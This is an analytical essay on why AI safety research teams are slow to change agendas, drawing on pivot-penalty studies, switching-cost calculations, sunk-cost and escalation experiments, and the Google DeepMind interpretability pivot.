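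A small gain in reliability could take much longer to achieve. With 100 researchers and B at 50.1%, a fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. A ring found it every time but needed 1,977 rounds, or about 165 years if each round took a month.

An AI safety agenda may have only a dozen or so researchers and rather noisy tests, so the effect could well occur there. Nobody can be sure, because the success rates of real agendas are unknown. Even where the effect does occur, Rosenstock and colleagues point out better remedies than limiting which results researchers see. Some people can keep testing the less promising option, or the field can demand more data before it drops an option, and in both cases everyone still sees all the evidence.

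The models also leave out much of what makes redirection hard in practice. They have no deadline, but a safety method may be useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Their success rates never change, although new AI systems can make an agenda more or less valuable within a year. Every researcher in Zollman's model runs the same number of trials. In a real field, one company may have far more computing power than all the universities working on the same agenda, and if it leaves, most of the new evidence may stop coming.

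The most important thing missing from Zollman's model is probably the difficulty of switching. Its researchers can change options every round without penalty, and they do so on the slightest evidence, so making them a little more stubborn helps. Real researchers have theses, grants and reputations that already discourage them from switching, so a field may have all the persistence it needs without anyone encouraging more.

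### Planned diversity and inertia

A field can keep people on a less promising agenda through planned diversity or through inertia. With planned diversity, someone decides that a minority should stay, roughly how many, and what they might still find out, whereas with inertia most people stay because nobody has decided anything. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of effort depends on institutions as well as on the unplanned effect of individual choices. A large funder, for example, can pay for a minority directly.

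*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) lists "behavioral inertia" among the things that can help a group find better solutions, because it delays agreement while people are still exploring. But inertia doesn't ensure that the right number of people stay with an approach, or that they leave when they have learned enough.

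An example with 100 researchers and two agendas shows how much the number of researchers on each agenda matters. In Rubin and Schneider's equations, n people on the stronger agenda succeed with probability n/(n + 10), and m people on the weaker one succeed with probability m/(m + 50). If the two successes are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is as follows:

| On the stronger agenda | On the weaker agenda | Chance of at least one success |
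|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90.9% |
| 90 | 10 | 91.7% |
| 70 | 30 | 92.2% |
| 30 | 70 | 89.6% |
| 10 | 90 | 82.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 66.7% |

Suppose 90 of the researchers are on an agenda that a decisive finding has just shown to be the weaker one. If nobody moves, the field has an 82.1% chance of success. The best response is to move 60 of them to the stronger agenda and keep 30 where they are, which raises the chance to 92.2%. Moving all 90 would be 1.3 percentage points worse than that, while moving nobody would be 10 points worse. The first researchers to move make the most difference, and moving just 20 would close about three-quarters of the 10-point gap.

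The minority adds little here because the stronger agenda is almost sure to succeed if enough people work on it. In the chemists' example, by contrast, crystallography had a 40% chance of failing however many people used it, and adding a second method raised the community's chance of success by 30 percentage points. The best size for the minority therefore depends heavily on how likely the leading agenda is to fail even with plenty of staff. That risk is hard to rule out for any AI safety agenda, which is a good argument for keeping some people on the alternatives but a much weaker one for keeping 90.

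Headcounts alone don't show whether a field planned its diversity. Thirty people might remain on the weaker agenda because a funder chose to support them, or because their contracts have two years to run. One test is whether the group would shrink if new evidence made the agenda look hopeless. A planned minority would shrink because the reason for having it would be gone, but people there through inertia would probably stay until something else made them leave.

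A majority can also get stuck even when all its members think carefully about where to work. Kitcher considered methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people join. Suppose the second method in the chemists' example needs 30 people to reach its full 30% chance of success, and its first few recruits add very little. A chemist who was the only one to leave crystallography would have about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying. If ten left together, each would have nearly a 0.8% chance. All ten would be better off moving together, but none would want to go first. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director with the power to move the whole group.

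## What researchers lose by changing topic

A laboratory director who can move a whole group, as in Kitcher's solution, still has to accept that the group will get less done for a while. The switching cost is the output, time, money or standing that researchers lose by moving to a new agenda. Unlike the sunk cost of work already done, it lies in the future, so it is a legitimate reason to hesitate.

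One thing researchers lose by changing topic is expertise. Someone who has spent three years on SAEs knows which results to distrust and which experiments will waste a month, and much of that knowledge is useless in another agenda. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that the impact of biomedical researchers' papers rose by 25.7% when their specialisation increased by one standard deviation. The gain was smaller for researchers further into their careers.

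Researchers also have to replace their tools. In machine learning these are mostly code, datasets and trained models, while a biologist may need a new instrument that costs more than $100,000. They also need collaborators who know the new subject, and reviewers, employers and readers who have some reason to trust them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a disadvantage of this kind in doctoral admissions. Applicants who changed discipline by an average amount were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, against a typical admission rate of 15%. A reference from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, but the main estimate was too noisy to be sure.

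### Measuring the pivot penalty

The largest study of what happens when researchers change topic covers most of science. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each paper departed from its author's recent work by looking at the journals it cited. They turned the paper's references into a list of numbers, one for each journal, and did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. If a and b are the two lists, then

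pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of journal citation counts, one for the researcher's recent papers and one for the new paper. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and a new paper cites B 30 times and journal C 40 times. The cosine is (40 × 30) / (50 × 50) = 0.48, so the pivot size is 0.52.

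Among researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020, one who switched from modelling crime data to forecasting the epidemic had a pivot score of 0.95. Another, who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, scored 0.51. A third, who had already worked on a related coronavirus, scored 0.18.

Hill and colleagues found that papers tended to have less impact the further they departed from their authors' earlier work, a pattern called the pivot penalty. Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields they examined, and in most of them it had grown steeper over time.

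Papers with large pivots were also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints released between 2015 and 2018. Almost all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with only two-thirds of those with the largest.

### The same author in the same journal

The gap between 7.4% and 2.2% overstates what a given person would lose, because people who make large pivots may differ from those who don't. For instance, they may be leaving a topic because they were doing badly at it. In a sample of 3.7 million author-paper pairs from 2005 to 2010, Hill and colleagues found that a full pivot, from 0 to 1, went with a fall of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a high-impact paper. When they compared only papers by the same person, the fall was 4.1 points, so differences between people accounted for nearly half of the 7.5-point fall.

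They then tested whether reputation explained the rest of the penalty. A new audience might overlook good work by a stranger, and editors might send it to a lesser journal. If that explained everything, the penalty should disappear between two papers that the same author published in the same journal. It fell by about a quarter, to 3.1 points, so journals and their readers explain only a minority of the loss. The test can't rule out reputation altogether, because a general journal such as *Nature* has many separate audiences, and an author may be well known to only one of them.

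Another weakness of comparing researchers with themselves is that a side project can count as a large pivot, as when a statistician helps with one medical paper but keeps the same agenda. If researchers put less effort into side projects, some of the remaining penalty reflects divided attention and is weak evidence about people who move for good.

### How far researchers moved after a retraction

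A retraction more closely resembles what a group faces when evidence goes against its agenda, because the bad news comes from outside. For 13,455 retracted papers, Hill and colleagues identified 164,988 researchers who had not written the paper but had cited it before its retraction, and so had been using work that suddenly looked unreliable.

For comparison, the team chose 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journals and years, and matched the two groups on how much they had published. It then measured how each group changed after the retraction and subtracted one change from the other. Any trend that affected both groups, such as a general rise in pivoting, would cancel out.

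The researchers who had cited a retracted paper did move, but not far. Their average pivot size rose by 0.025 more than that of the comparison group, and their chance of producing a high-impact paper fell by 0.4 percentage points. The 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, and so presumably relied on it more, moved further and lost more:

| | Cited it at least once | Cited it at least twice |
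|---|---|---|
| Rise in pivot size | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Fall in high-impact rate | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Fall, counting two years of citations | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

When a scientist enters a new broad field (the database divides all research into 22), average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. The typical response to a retraction was an eighth of that increase. That average could include a few people who moved a long way and many who didn't move at all. Citing a paper once is also weak evidence of depending on it, and one bad paper rarely discredits a whole line of work. The result therefore shows that people change direction slightly, on average, after modest bad news.

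The fall in impact is harder to interpret, because a retraction can also put readers off the whole topic, and then even people who stay will lose citations. If pivoting caused all of the fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a high-impact paper by about 16 percentage points, four times the figure from comparing authors with themselves.

A smaller study in psychology clearly shows the same problem. In 2015 a large project reported that 64 of 100 psychology papers from 2008 had failed to replicate, and Hill and colleagues studied 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed papers. Their pivot size rose by 0.014 and their high-impact rate fell by 1.5 points. Scaled up to a full pivot, that fall would be more than 100 points, which is impossible, so something besides the change of topic, or chance, must have contributed. Still, a failed replication resembles the failed tests of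 SAEs more than a retraction does, and the researchers who had relied on the failed work barely changed direction.

### The rush into COVID-19 research

The pandemic drew researchers to a new topic instead of driving them from an old one. The 2020 papers were too recent to have gathered many citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each by how often its journal had published high-impact work. They found that larger pivots again went with lower scores, even after adjusting for the researchers' earlier impact, career age, team size, new collaborators and funding.

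Researchers who wrote about COVID-19 worked in bigger teams than usual for their field, with 1.5 more authors on average, and more of their co-authors were new to them. Bigger teams and new co-authors were both associated with higher impact, but neither removed the penalty for changing topic. Bringing in people with the missing expertise therefore seems to make up for only part of the loss.

Among these COVID-19 papers, though, the penalty appeared in only about 60% of fields, compared with about 90% for other research published in 2020. Some fields had only a few dozen of these papers, so chance will have reversed the relationship in some of them. It's also plausible that researchers lose less by entering a topic when nobody has a long head start. AI safety researchers are sometimes in that position, for example when a new generation of models behaves in a way no one has studied before.

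### How much money it takes to redirect a scientist

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what it takes to persuade scientists to change topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside money for research on chosen subjects and invites applications. Myers examined more than 20 million possible pairings of a scientist with one of these invitations, using data on how much money was on offer, how similar the subject was to the scientist's earlier papers, and whether the scientist applied.

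Scientists applied in only about 5 of every 10,000 pairings of a scientist with a grant subject, and the subject's similarity to their work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimated that a scientist would need a fourfold rise in expected grant funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to past work. One standard deviation is a small change. In the appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project, and testing a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys, would be a standard deviation further away. Marginal Revolution's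 *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early version, which gave the cost as an extra $1 million a year. In the published abstract, Myers says only that a small change takes a substantial amount of funding.

This price covers lost productivity, new equipment, and many scientists' preference for the work they already do. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) reported in its summary of the early version that many grant winners went back to their old interests once the money ended. But the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, and Myers thought this might more than make up for the extra cost. A funder who wants people to work on a new safety agenda will probably spend less by finding researchers whose past work is already close to it than by paying a premium to those whose work is less related.

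### What citations leave out

Citations are a poor measure of what a safety researcher is trying to achieve. A clear demonstration that a popular monitoring method fails could prevent a serious mistake and still attract few citations, particularly if it persuades people to stop writing about the method. Someone who enters a neglected area also has fewer potential readers. Hill and colleagues found that patents had lower market value when they departed further from the inventor's earlier work, and that later patents referred less often to scientific papers with large pivots. The penalty is therefore probably not just a quirk of academic citation, but none of these measures would detect a reduction in risk from AI.

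The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data but found the benefits of pivoting under-explored. The evaluator also asked whether the rewards might come later, and why the measure used journals rather than fields. Results in the supplement to the published paper reasonably answer both technical questions. The penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years, and it remained when they classified references by field.

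However, a ten-year window doesn't show whether an author gets better at a new topic, because it only measures how readers received one paper. The author's first paper on the topic may well stay obscure while the fifth becomes important. By the fifth, the author will probably have been citing the new literature for several years, so the measure will no longer count the paper as a pivot. The pivot penalty is therefore best read as what a researcher loses during the transition. It doesn't show how good the researcher will be at the new work afterwards, which matters more for anyone planning to stay.

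### Evidence from machine learning

The journal measure works poorly for computer science because publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so researchers who stay on one subject can appear to pivot every year. The larger computing fields showed the usual penalty, but three small ones, including distributed computing, showed a slight advantage for larger pivots.

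In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the conferences ICML or NeurIPS in the decade before 2013, when deep learning began to displace older statistical methods. For each year, they measured how similar the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers were to those of that person's earlier ones.

Before 2013, staying close to earlier work had no clear relationship with citations per paper. Afterwards, each increase of 0.1 in similarity to earlier work (on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with a fall of 1.77 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. The same increase was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year. Researchers who moved further from their old work wrote fewer papers, but those papers ranked higher by citations. This citation advantage was close to zero until 2015 and kept growing up to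 2022.

The two studies count failure differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, although it appears to. Bao and colleagues included only papers accepted by leading conferences, so a researcher who struggled with a new method would have fewer papers in their data rather than worse ones. When they multiplied the number of papers by citation rank, researchers who stayed closest to their earlier work scored highest. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs, the more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year, while the difference in impact was about one point and could have been due to chance.

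Deep learning was also an unusually good topic to switch to. A researcher who leaves one safety agenda for another can't count on the new one becoming the basis of the whole field within a decade. If even those who moved towards deep learning lost output and waited years for a benefit, researchers who make a more ordinary change of agenda could take a long time to make up for the output they lose.

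Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had an easier time, reporting that their skills transferred well when they left fundamental SAE research for more practical problems. They kept their employer, their colleagues and their access to models, and they still needed to know how to examine a network's activations, so they avoided most of the usual losses from changing topic. They had also chosen the move themselves. Their report is good evidence about moves between related agendas inside a well-equipped company, but weak evidence about how a doctoral student would fare after leaving interpretability for, say, hardware security.

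### When a move pays for itself

Whether a move is worthwhile depends on how much time remains to recover the loss. Suppose the old agenda yields v units of value a month and the new one yields w. Changing agenda costs s months of output, and the researcher is planning over a horizon of H months. Staying then yields vH in total and moving yields w(H − s), so moving pays when

v / w < 1 − s / H.

If changing topic takes 6 months and the planning horizon is 24 months, the change is worthwhile as long as the old agenda is worth less than 75% as much per month as the new one. With a horizon of 60 months, the threshold is 90%. The table lists the thresholds for other cases.

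| Horizon | 3 months lost | 6 months lost | 12 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 24 months | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 60 months | 95% | 90% | 80% |

A lost month here means a month of full output, so a researcher who works at a third of normal productivity for nine months loses six. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of s for AI safety, and a decline in citations can't be converted into months, so the rule is mainly useful for seeing how much the answer depends on the horizon.

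After the failed test in the earlier Bayesian example, a year of work on the old method was worth about 76% as much as a year on its rival. A researcher who would lose 6 months by switching should narrowly prefer to stay if the horizon is 24 months, but should switch if it is 60 months. A new recruit who would have to learn either method from scratch should choose the rival in both cases. A laboratory can therefore have good reason to hire people to work on the rival method before it has good reason to retrain its existing researchers.

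The time horizon for a new agenda ends when the researcher leaves, when the agenda stops being useful or when someone needs the results, whichever comes first. So people who expect dangerous AI systems within a year or two should be reluctant to change agenda for a modest improvement. They should still leave an agenda that has become almost worthless, since any output from the new one would be a gain.

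Delay also reduces the time left to benefit from a move. Suppose the old agenda is worth half as much as the new one, moving takes 6 months, and 24 months remain. Moving at once yields 18 months of the better work, while staying yields the equivalent of 12. If the group waits a year, only 12 months remain and the threshold for moving drops to 50%, so moving gains nothing. The group could then defend staying with a correct calculation, but only because it had waited.

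Researchers and the field may also put different values into the formula. A postdoc who needs two more papers to get a job may reasonably find the old agenda more valuable than the new one, even if the old one now contributes almost nothing to safety. Better evidence about the agenda won't change the postdoc's decision then, but an employer's promise not to hold a year with few publications against applicants might.

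### Whether AI agents make it cheaper to move

AI agents that write code and search the literature could considerably reduce what researchers lose by changing topic. They should help most with tools, since a newcomer can ask an agent to set up an unfamiliar experiment instead of spending weeks learning how. They can also explain papers, though a newcomer is less likely than an expert to notice when an explanation is wrong. It's harder to see how they would supply a reputation or trusted colleagues.

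If agents halved the loss from 6 months to 3, the threshold for a 24-month horizon would rise from 75% to 87.5%, so smaller improvements would justify a move. But agents may also speed up AI development, making agendas go out of date sooner. If the horizon also halved, from 24 months to 12, the threshold would return to 75%. Experts who stay on the old agenda will use agents too. If agents help equally on both agendas, the ratio v / w doesn't change, but if they are more productive under someone who can spot their errors, people would have another reason to stay.

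Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has not so far made scientists more adventurous. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers that James Evans and colleagues published in *Nature* in January. They found that scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The study doesn't show what scientists would have lost by changing topic. Established fields have more data for AI to work on, and ambitious scientists may have adopted AI because they already published a lot. The papers also predate the agents of late 2026, which can do far more of a research project unaided. The findings still count against assuming that scientists will change topic more often as research becomes easier.

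### Retraining staff or hiring specialists

An organisation can avoid some of the switching cost by hiring people who already know the new agenda. Recruitment takes time, but existing staff can continue with the old work until the specialist arrives. Suppose a laboratory has one post to fill. Retraining the current researcher costs s months. Finding a specialist takes r months, during which the current researcher carries on as before, and the specialist then needs t months to settle in. Hiring is better when

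s − t > r(1 − v / w).

With s = 6, t = 2 and r = 6, hiring is better if the old agenda is still worth half as much as the new one, because 4 is greater than 3. If the old agenda is worth only a fifth as much, the right-hand side rises to 4.8 and retraining is better. The worse the old agenda looks, the more an organization loses by waiting for the ideal candidate.

The calculation makes hiring look better than it is for the field as a whole. AI safety is a small field, so hiring a specialist will often leave a vacancy at another safety group. The researcher who loses the post also has to go elsewhere, and will lose something by switching to new work there. Hiring from outside the field avoids taking a specialist from another safety group, but outsiders may need time to learn which safety questions matter.

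Most groups can both retrain existing staff and hire specialists. In Bao and colleagues' sample, the share of co-authors a researcher had not worked with before rose after 2013, which suggests that established machine-learning researchers learned deep learning partly by working with newcomers. One specialist could teach several existing staff and help them avoid beginners' mistakes.

It's less clear whom to retrain. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in roughly their first 12 years and more than average later. Hill and colleagues estimated that a full pivot lowered the chance of a high-impact paper by 5 percentage points for researchers in their first three years and by 3.1 points for those with ten years or more, but the difference was within the margin of error. Senior researchers may find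 a move easier because they have secure jobs and wide contacts, but they seem less inclined to make one. Among the machine-learning researchers, those who had been publishing the most stayed closest to their earlier work.

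## Why teams defend work they have already invested in

Some researchers stay with an old agenda even when switching to a new one would be easy. Four motives for this are easily confused: the sunk-cost effect, escalation of commitment, team identity and reputational risk.

One way to tell whether switching costs explain why a researcher stays on an agenda is to imagine a newcomer with the same skills, contract and prospects but no past work on it. If the newcomer would also stay, switching costs are enough to explain the choice. Otherwise, something else is keeping the researcher there.

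*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defines the sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. Evidence for the effect would be two groups with equal prospects where the group that had spent more was more likely to continue.

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what has already been invested in it. According to Schultze and colleagues (2012), the usual evidence is that people who made the original decision reinvest more than people who didn't. For example, a lab's founding director might ask for more staff after a failed test, when a new director with the same results would make cuts.

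If team identity is the cause, people defend a method because it is part of who they are as a group. New recruits, who have invested nothing yet, would defend it about as firmly as veterans, and people who moved to another team would soon lose interest in defending it. In a 1996 study by Dietz-Uhler, people who identified with their group were willing to commit more money to a losing project and gave more arguments for it.

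Reputational risk is the possibility that people could lose standing by admitting a mistake. It would show up as a difference between what researchers say about the agenda in an anonymous survey and at a conference. The potential loss gives a researcher one real reason not to switch agendas, even though the field benefits from the admission.

A founder may well have all four motives at once, so they are hard to tell apart by watching real laboratories. Psychologists have tried to separate them with experiments.

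### Arkes and Blumer's experiments

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known study, 48 students imagined running a company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. In the scenario, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one when the project is 90% complete. Forty-one of the students said the company should spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million on starting such a plane after the rival's had appeared, and only 10 said yes.

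The difference is large, but the two stories differ in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million finishes a $10 million plane, while in the second it buys a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer tried to fix this by raising the budget in the second story to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But getting a finished plane then required spending ten times as much as in the first story. A cleaner test would offer a company somebody else's nearly finished plane.

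In another scenario, 61 students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Thirty-three chose the expensive trip. When 86 other students imagined winning their choice of the two trips in a radio contest, 44 chose the expensive one. The higher price evidently attracted people even when they had paid nothing, so the first result is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost effect than it appears.

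Arkes and Blumer also ran a field study. They randomly gave the first 60 buyers of a $15 theatre season ticket either no discount, $2 off or $7 off, and later excluded six people who had come as couples. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. This difference was statistically significant only because the test was one-sided, and there was no significant difference over the last five plays. The study is modest evidence that the effect may be real, and it suggests that the influence of past spending fades within a year.

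Two other results are more relevant to research teams. Students who had already put money into the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those who had not, so a team that has invested heavily may sincerely believe in its agenda. In another scenario, students could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent printing press for $10,000. Of those who had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 (77%) would buy it, compared with 43 of 81 (53%) of those who had just spent that amount on another press. A laboratory that has recently built expensive tools for one method could be similarly reluctant to adopt a cheap and better one.

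### Staw's experiment and its replications

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested whether personal responsibility makes people invest more after a failure. Staw asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial officer. Half of them chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would receive $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that someone else had made the choice. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either better or worse than the other, and divided a further $20 million between the two. On average they gave the chosen line these amounts:

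| | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| Someone else made it | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Only the students who were responsible for a failing choice gave it more than half of the new money.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used the same scenario in Polish with 365 participants. Those who had made the first choice treated it no differently from those who had not, and both groups gave more to the line that was doing well. Unlike Staw, however, they did not have the participants who made the first choice write a short justification of it. This difference may matter for researchers, who regularly justify their agendas in proposals and papers.

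FORRT's replication database entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists this failed replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues was more favourable to the standard explanations of escalation, but its reliability depends on the quality of the studies it combined. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that a well-known experiment on reducing escalation also failed to replicate.

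The sunk-cost effect has a better replication record, though a mixed one. Białek and colleagues cite a successful replication from 2021 and a 2020 study in which the same participants showed the effect in hypothetical stories but the reverse in actual choices. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reproduced two of three studies from Arkes's later work on people's dislike of waste. Researchers invest mostly mental effort, for which the evidence is weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that direct replications of one apparent effect of this kind failed, and that psychologists still dispute whether mental effort produces a sunk-cost effect.

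Whoever started an agenda therefore won't necessarily be the main obstacle to ending it. Past investment probably influences some decisions, but a research director can't predict from these experiments how large the influence will be.

### When it makes sense to honour past investment

Past investment in a method can be evidence of how well it will work. A team that spent three years on a method presumably had reasons for choosing it, and has learned things that never appeared in its papers, such as which failures came from bugs. That knowledge should raise or lower the team's estimate of what the method will achieve. Once the team has made that adjustment, treating the three years as a separate reason to continue would count the same evidence twice.

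Persistence can also show that someone is reliable. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who increased their commitment after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who didn't. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. The observers also rewarded persistence when real money was at stake. A laboratory director might therefore persist to impress funders and recruits, without being confused about sunk costs.

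Reliability is valuable in research. Few doctoral students would join a group whose professor drops every project at the first bad result. But a professor can keep commitments to students without staying committed to a method, by letting current students finish their theses and putting every new student on something else.

### Structural inertia

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained slow change without assuming that anyone is biased. They argued that organisations are more likely to survive if they deliver consistent results and can account for how they used their resources. This requires keeping much the same routines and lines of authority from day to day, but such stable routines are also hard to change. Selection therefore favours reliable organisations that change slowly.

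Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as having structural inertia if it reorganises more slowly than its circumstances change. They expected inertia to increase with age and to be strongest in an organisation's core, which includes its mission and main technology. In their view, changing the core exposes even an old organisation to some of the risk a new one faces, because its staff have to learn new routines while competitors carry on with theirs.

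Their claim is about survival, and the research that survives may not be the best. A laboratory that steadily publishes competent papers on one method could satisfy its funders for years after the papers have stopped being useful. Selection may also have had little time to work in AI safety, where most organisations are young. But AI changes so quickly that even a fairly adaptable laboratory could count as inert by this definition.

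### How hiring, names and promotions tie a team to a method

A laboratory can become inert much faster than this theory suggests if it hires for one method. Under the earlier rule for when a move is worthwhile, with a horizon of 24 months, generalists who would lose 3 months by moving should leave if the old agenda is worth less than 87.5% as much as the new one, while specialists who would lose 9 months should leave only if it is worth less than 62.5%. If the old agenda is worth 75% as much, the generalists should move and the specialists should stay. The specialists' calculation is correct, but it depends on a hiring decision made years before. This is lock-in, in which earlier commitments make staying cheaper or easier than moving even when another agenda looks better.

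Specialists also tend to recruit people like themselves, because they write the job advertisements, judge the candidates, and are best at assessing work on their own method. When the director asks whether the method still has a future, nearly everyone consulted has a career that depends on the answer.

Naming a team after its method gives members another reason to defend that method. A "sparse autoencoder team" that stopped working on SAEs would have to explain why it should still exist, whereas an interpretability team can drop SAEs and keep its name and perhaps its budget. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had that advantage when it changed direction in 2025. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the team now looks for important safety problems on which interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage, whether or not the work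 counts as interpretability. Choosing problems this way makes it easier to change direction, but the team still starts from the people it has, so it is unlikely to conclude that it should have hired different ones.

Promoting a method's founders lets the people with the most to lose decide its future. They usually know its weaknesses better than anyone, but junior colleagues may hesitate to bring them bad results. But founders don't always resist bad results. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, helped found mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes SAEs. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda gave up on the field's most ambitious goal and said the field was probably too popular relative to other safety research. In the December talk, he warned, "It's really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research".

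A more junior researcher found it harder to leave while others were enthusiastic. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) describes joining the SAE "bandwagon", building tools for it and then searching for the mechanism that makes a small model refuse requests, without finding much of interest. Tan left after trying to make progress for six months, but felt "very conflicted" because optimism about interpretability was growing elsewhere. About three months later, Google DeepMind announced that it was also pulling back from SAEs.

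Past investment doesn't seem to have troubled Tan much. Six months is a short time, and Tan had a place waiting in January in a research programme with a different focus. Tan also mentions a lack of mentorship and little enthusiasm for fundamental methods, so disappointing results were only part of the reason for the change. Both accounts come from people who changed course and explained why in public. Researchers who stay with a method out of loyalty rarely write essays about it, so accounts like these can't show how common such loyalty is.

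### What happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Studies before 2019 had found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the more ordinary question of whether eminent scientists affect who works in their fields.

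They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They defined a small subfield around each paper that a scientist had published as senior author in the five years before death, using the US National Library of Medicine's measure of similarity to find articles on closely related topics. This gave 3,076 subfields. They then compared how publication changed after the death in these subfields and in 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matching the original papers by journal, year, citations and number of authors, and the scientists by age.

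Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had made up for the decline. The number of papers by these outsiders that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number that were rarely cited hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and were less likely to cite the dead scientist.

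Few of the eminent scientists could have used formal positions to keep rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were mostly unwilling to challenge such a prominent figure. This explanation is supported by the rise in outsiders' output, which was about 13% where the scientist had been in the more highly cited half. The rise was only 4% for the other half, and could be due to chance.

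Collaborators may have done some gatekeeping after the death. In the subfields of the more highly cited scientists, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14% where few or none of the collaborators had sat on grant panels, but didn't clearly rise where more of them had. Panel membership wasn't random, though, so something else about those subfields could explain the difference.

These results also do not show that the eminent scientists had been defending bad ideas. The outsiders' papers did not generally overturn earlier work, and nobody had first established that the old agenda was inferior. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. For AI safety, the study is about how easily new people and ideas enter a field, and it offers little evidence about how quickly existing members respond to a decisive finding.

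Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Where research requires expensive, specialised equipment, they expect access rules to favour insiders as successors. Safety research on the largest AI models is closer to that case than to most biology. If the founder of a safety research agenda leaves a company, the remaining colleagues will still have the company's models and computing power, which an outsider with a better idea may lack.

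## Why research on small image perturbations continued after its relevance was challenged

Attachment to past work can keep a team on an old agenda, but it doesn't explain why new people join it. Other causes probably mattered more in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model go wrong. The best-known kind is an image with changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. In 2018 a group of researchers, including one who had helped found the field, argued that work on such tiny changes had little to do with the security of real systems. Researchers were still publishing papers on these changes in October 2026.

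### The standard game

A computer stores a colour image as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. If x is the original list of n numbers and x′ is an altered version, the ℓp norm measures the size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (|x′₁ − x₁|ᵖ + |x′₂ − x₂|ᵖ + … + |x′ₙ − xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

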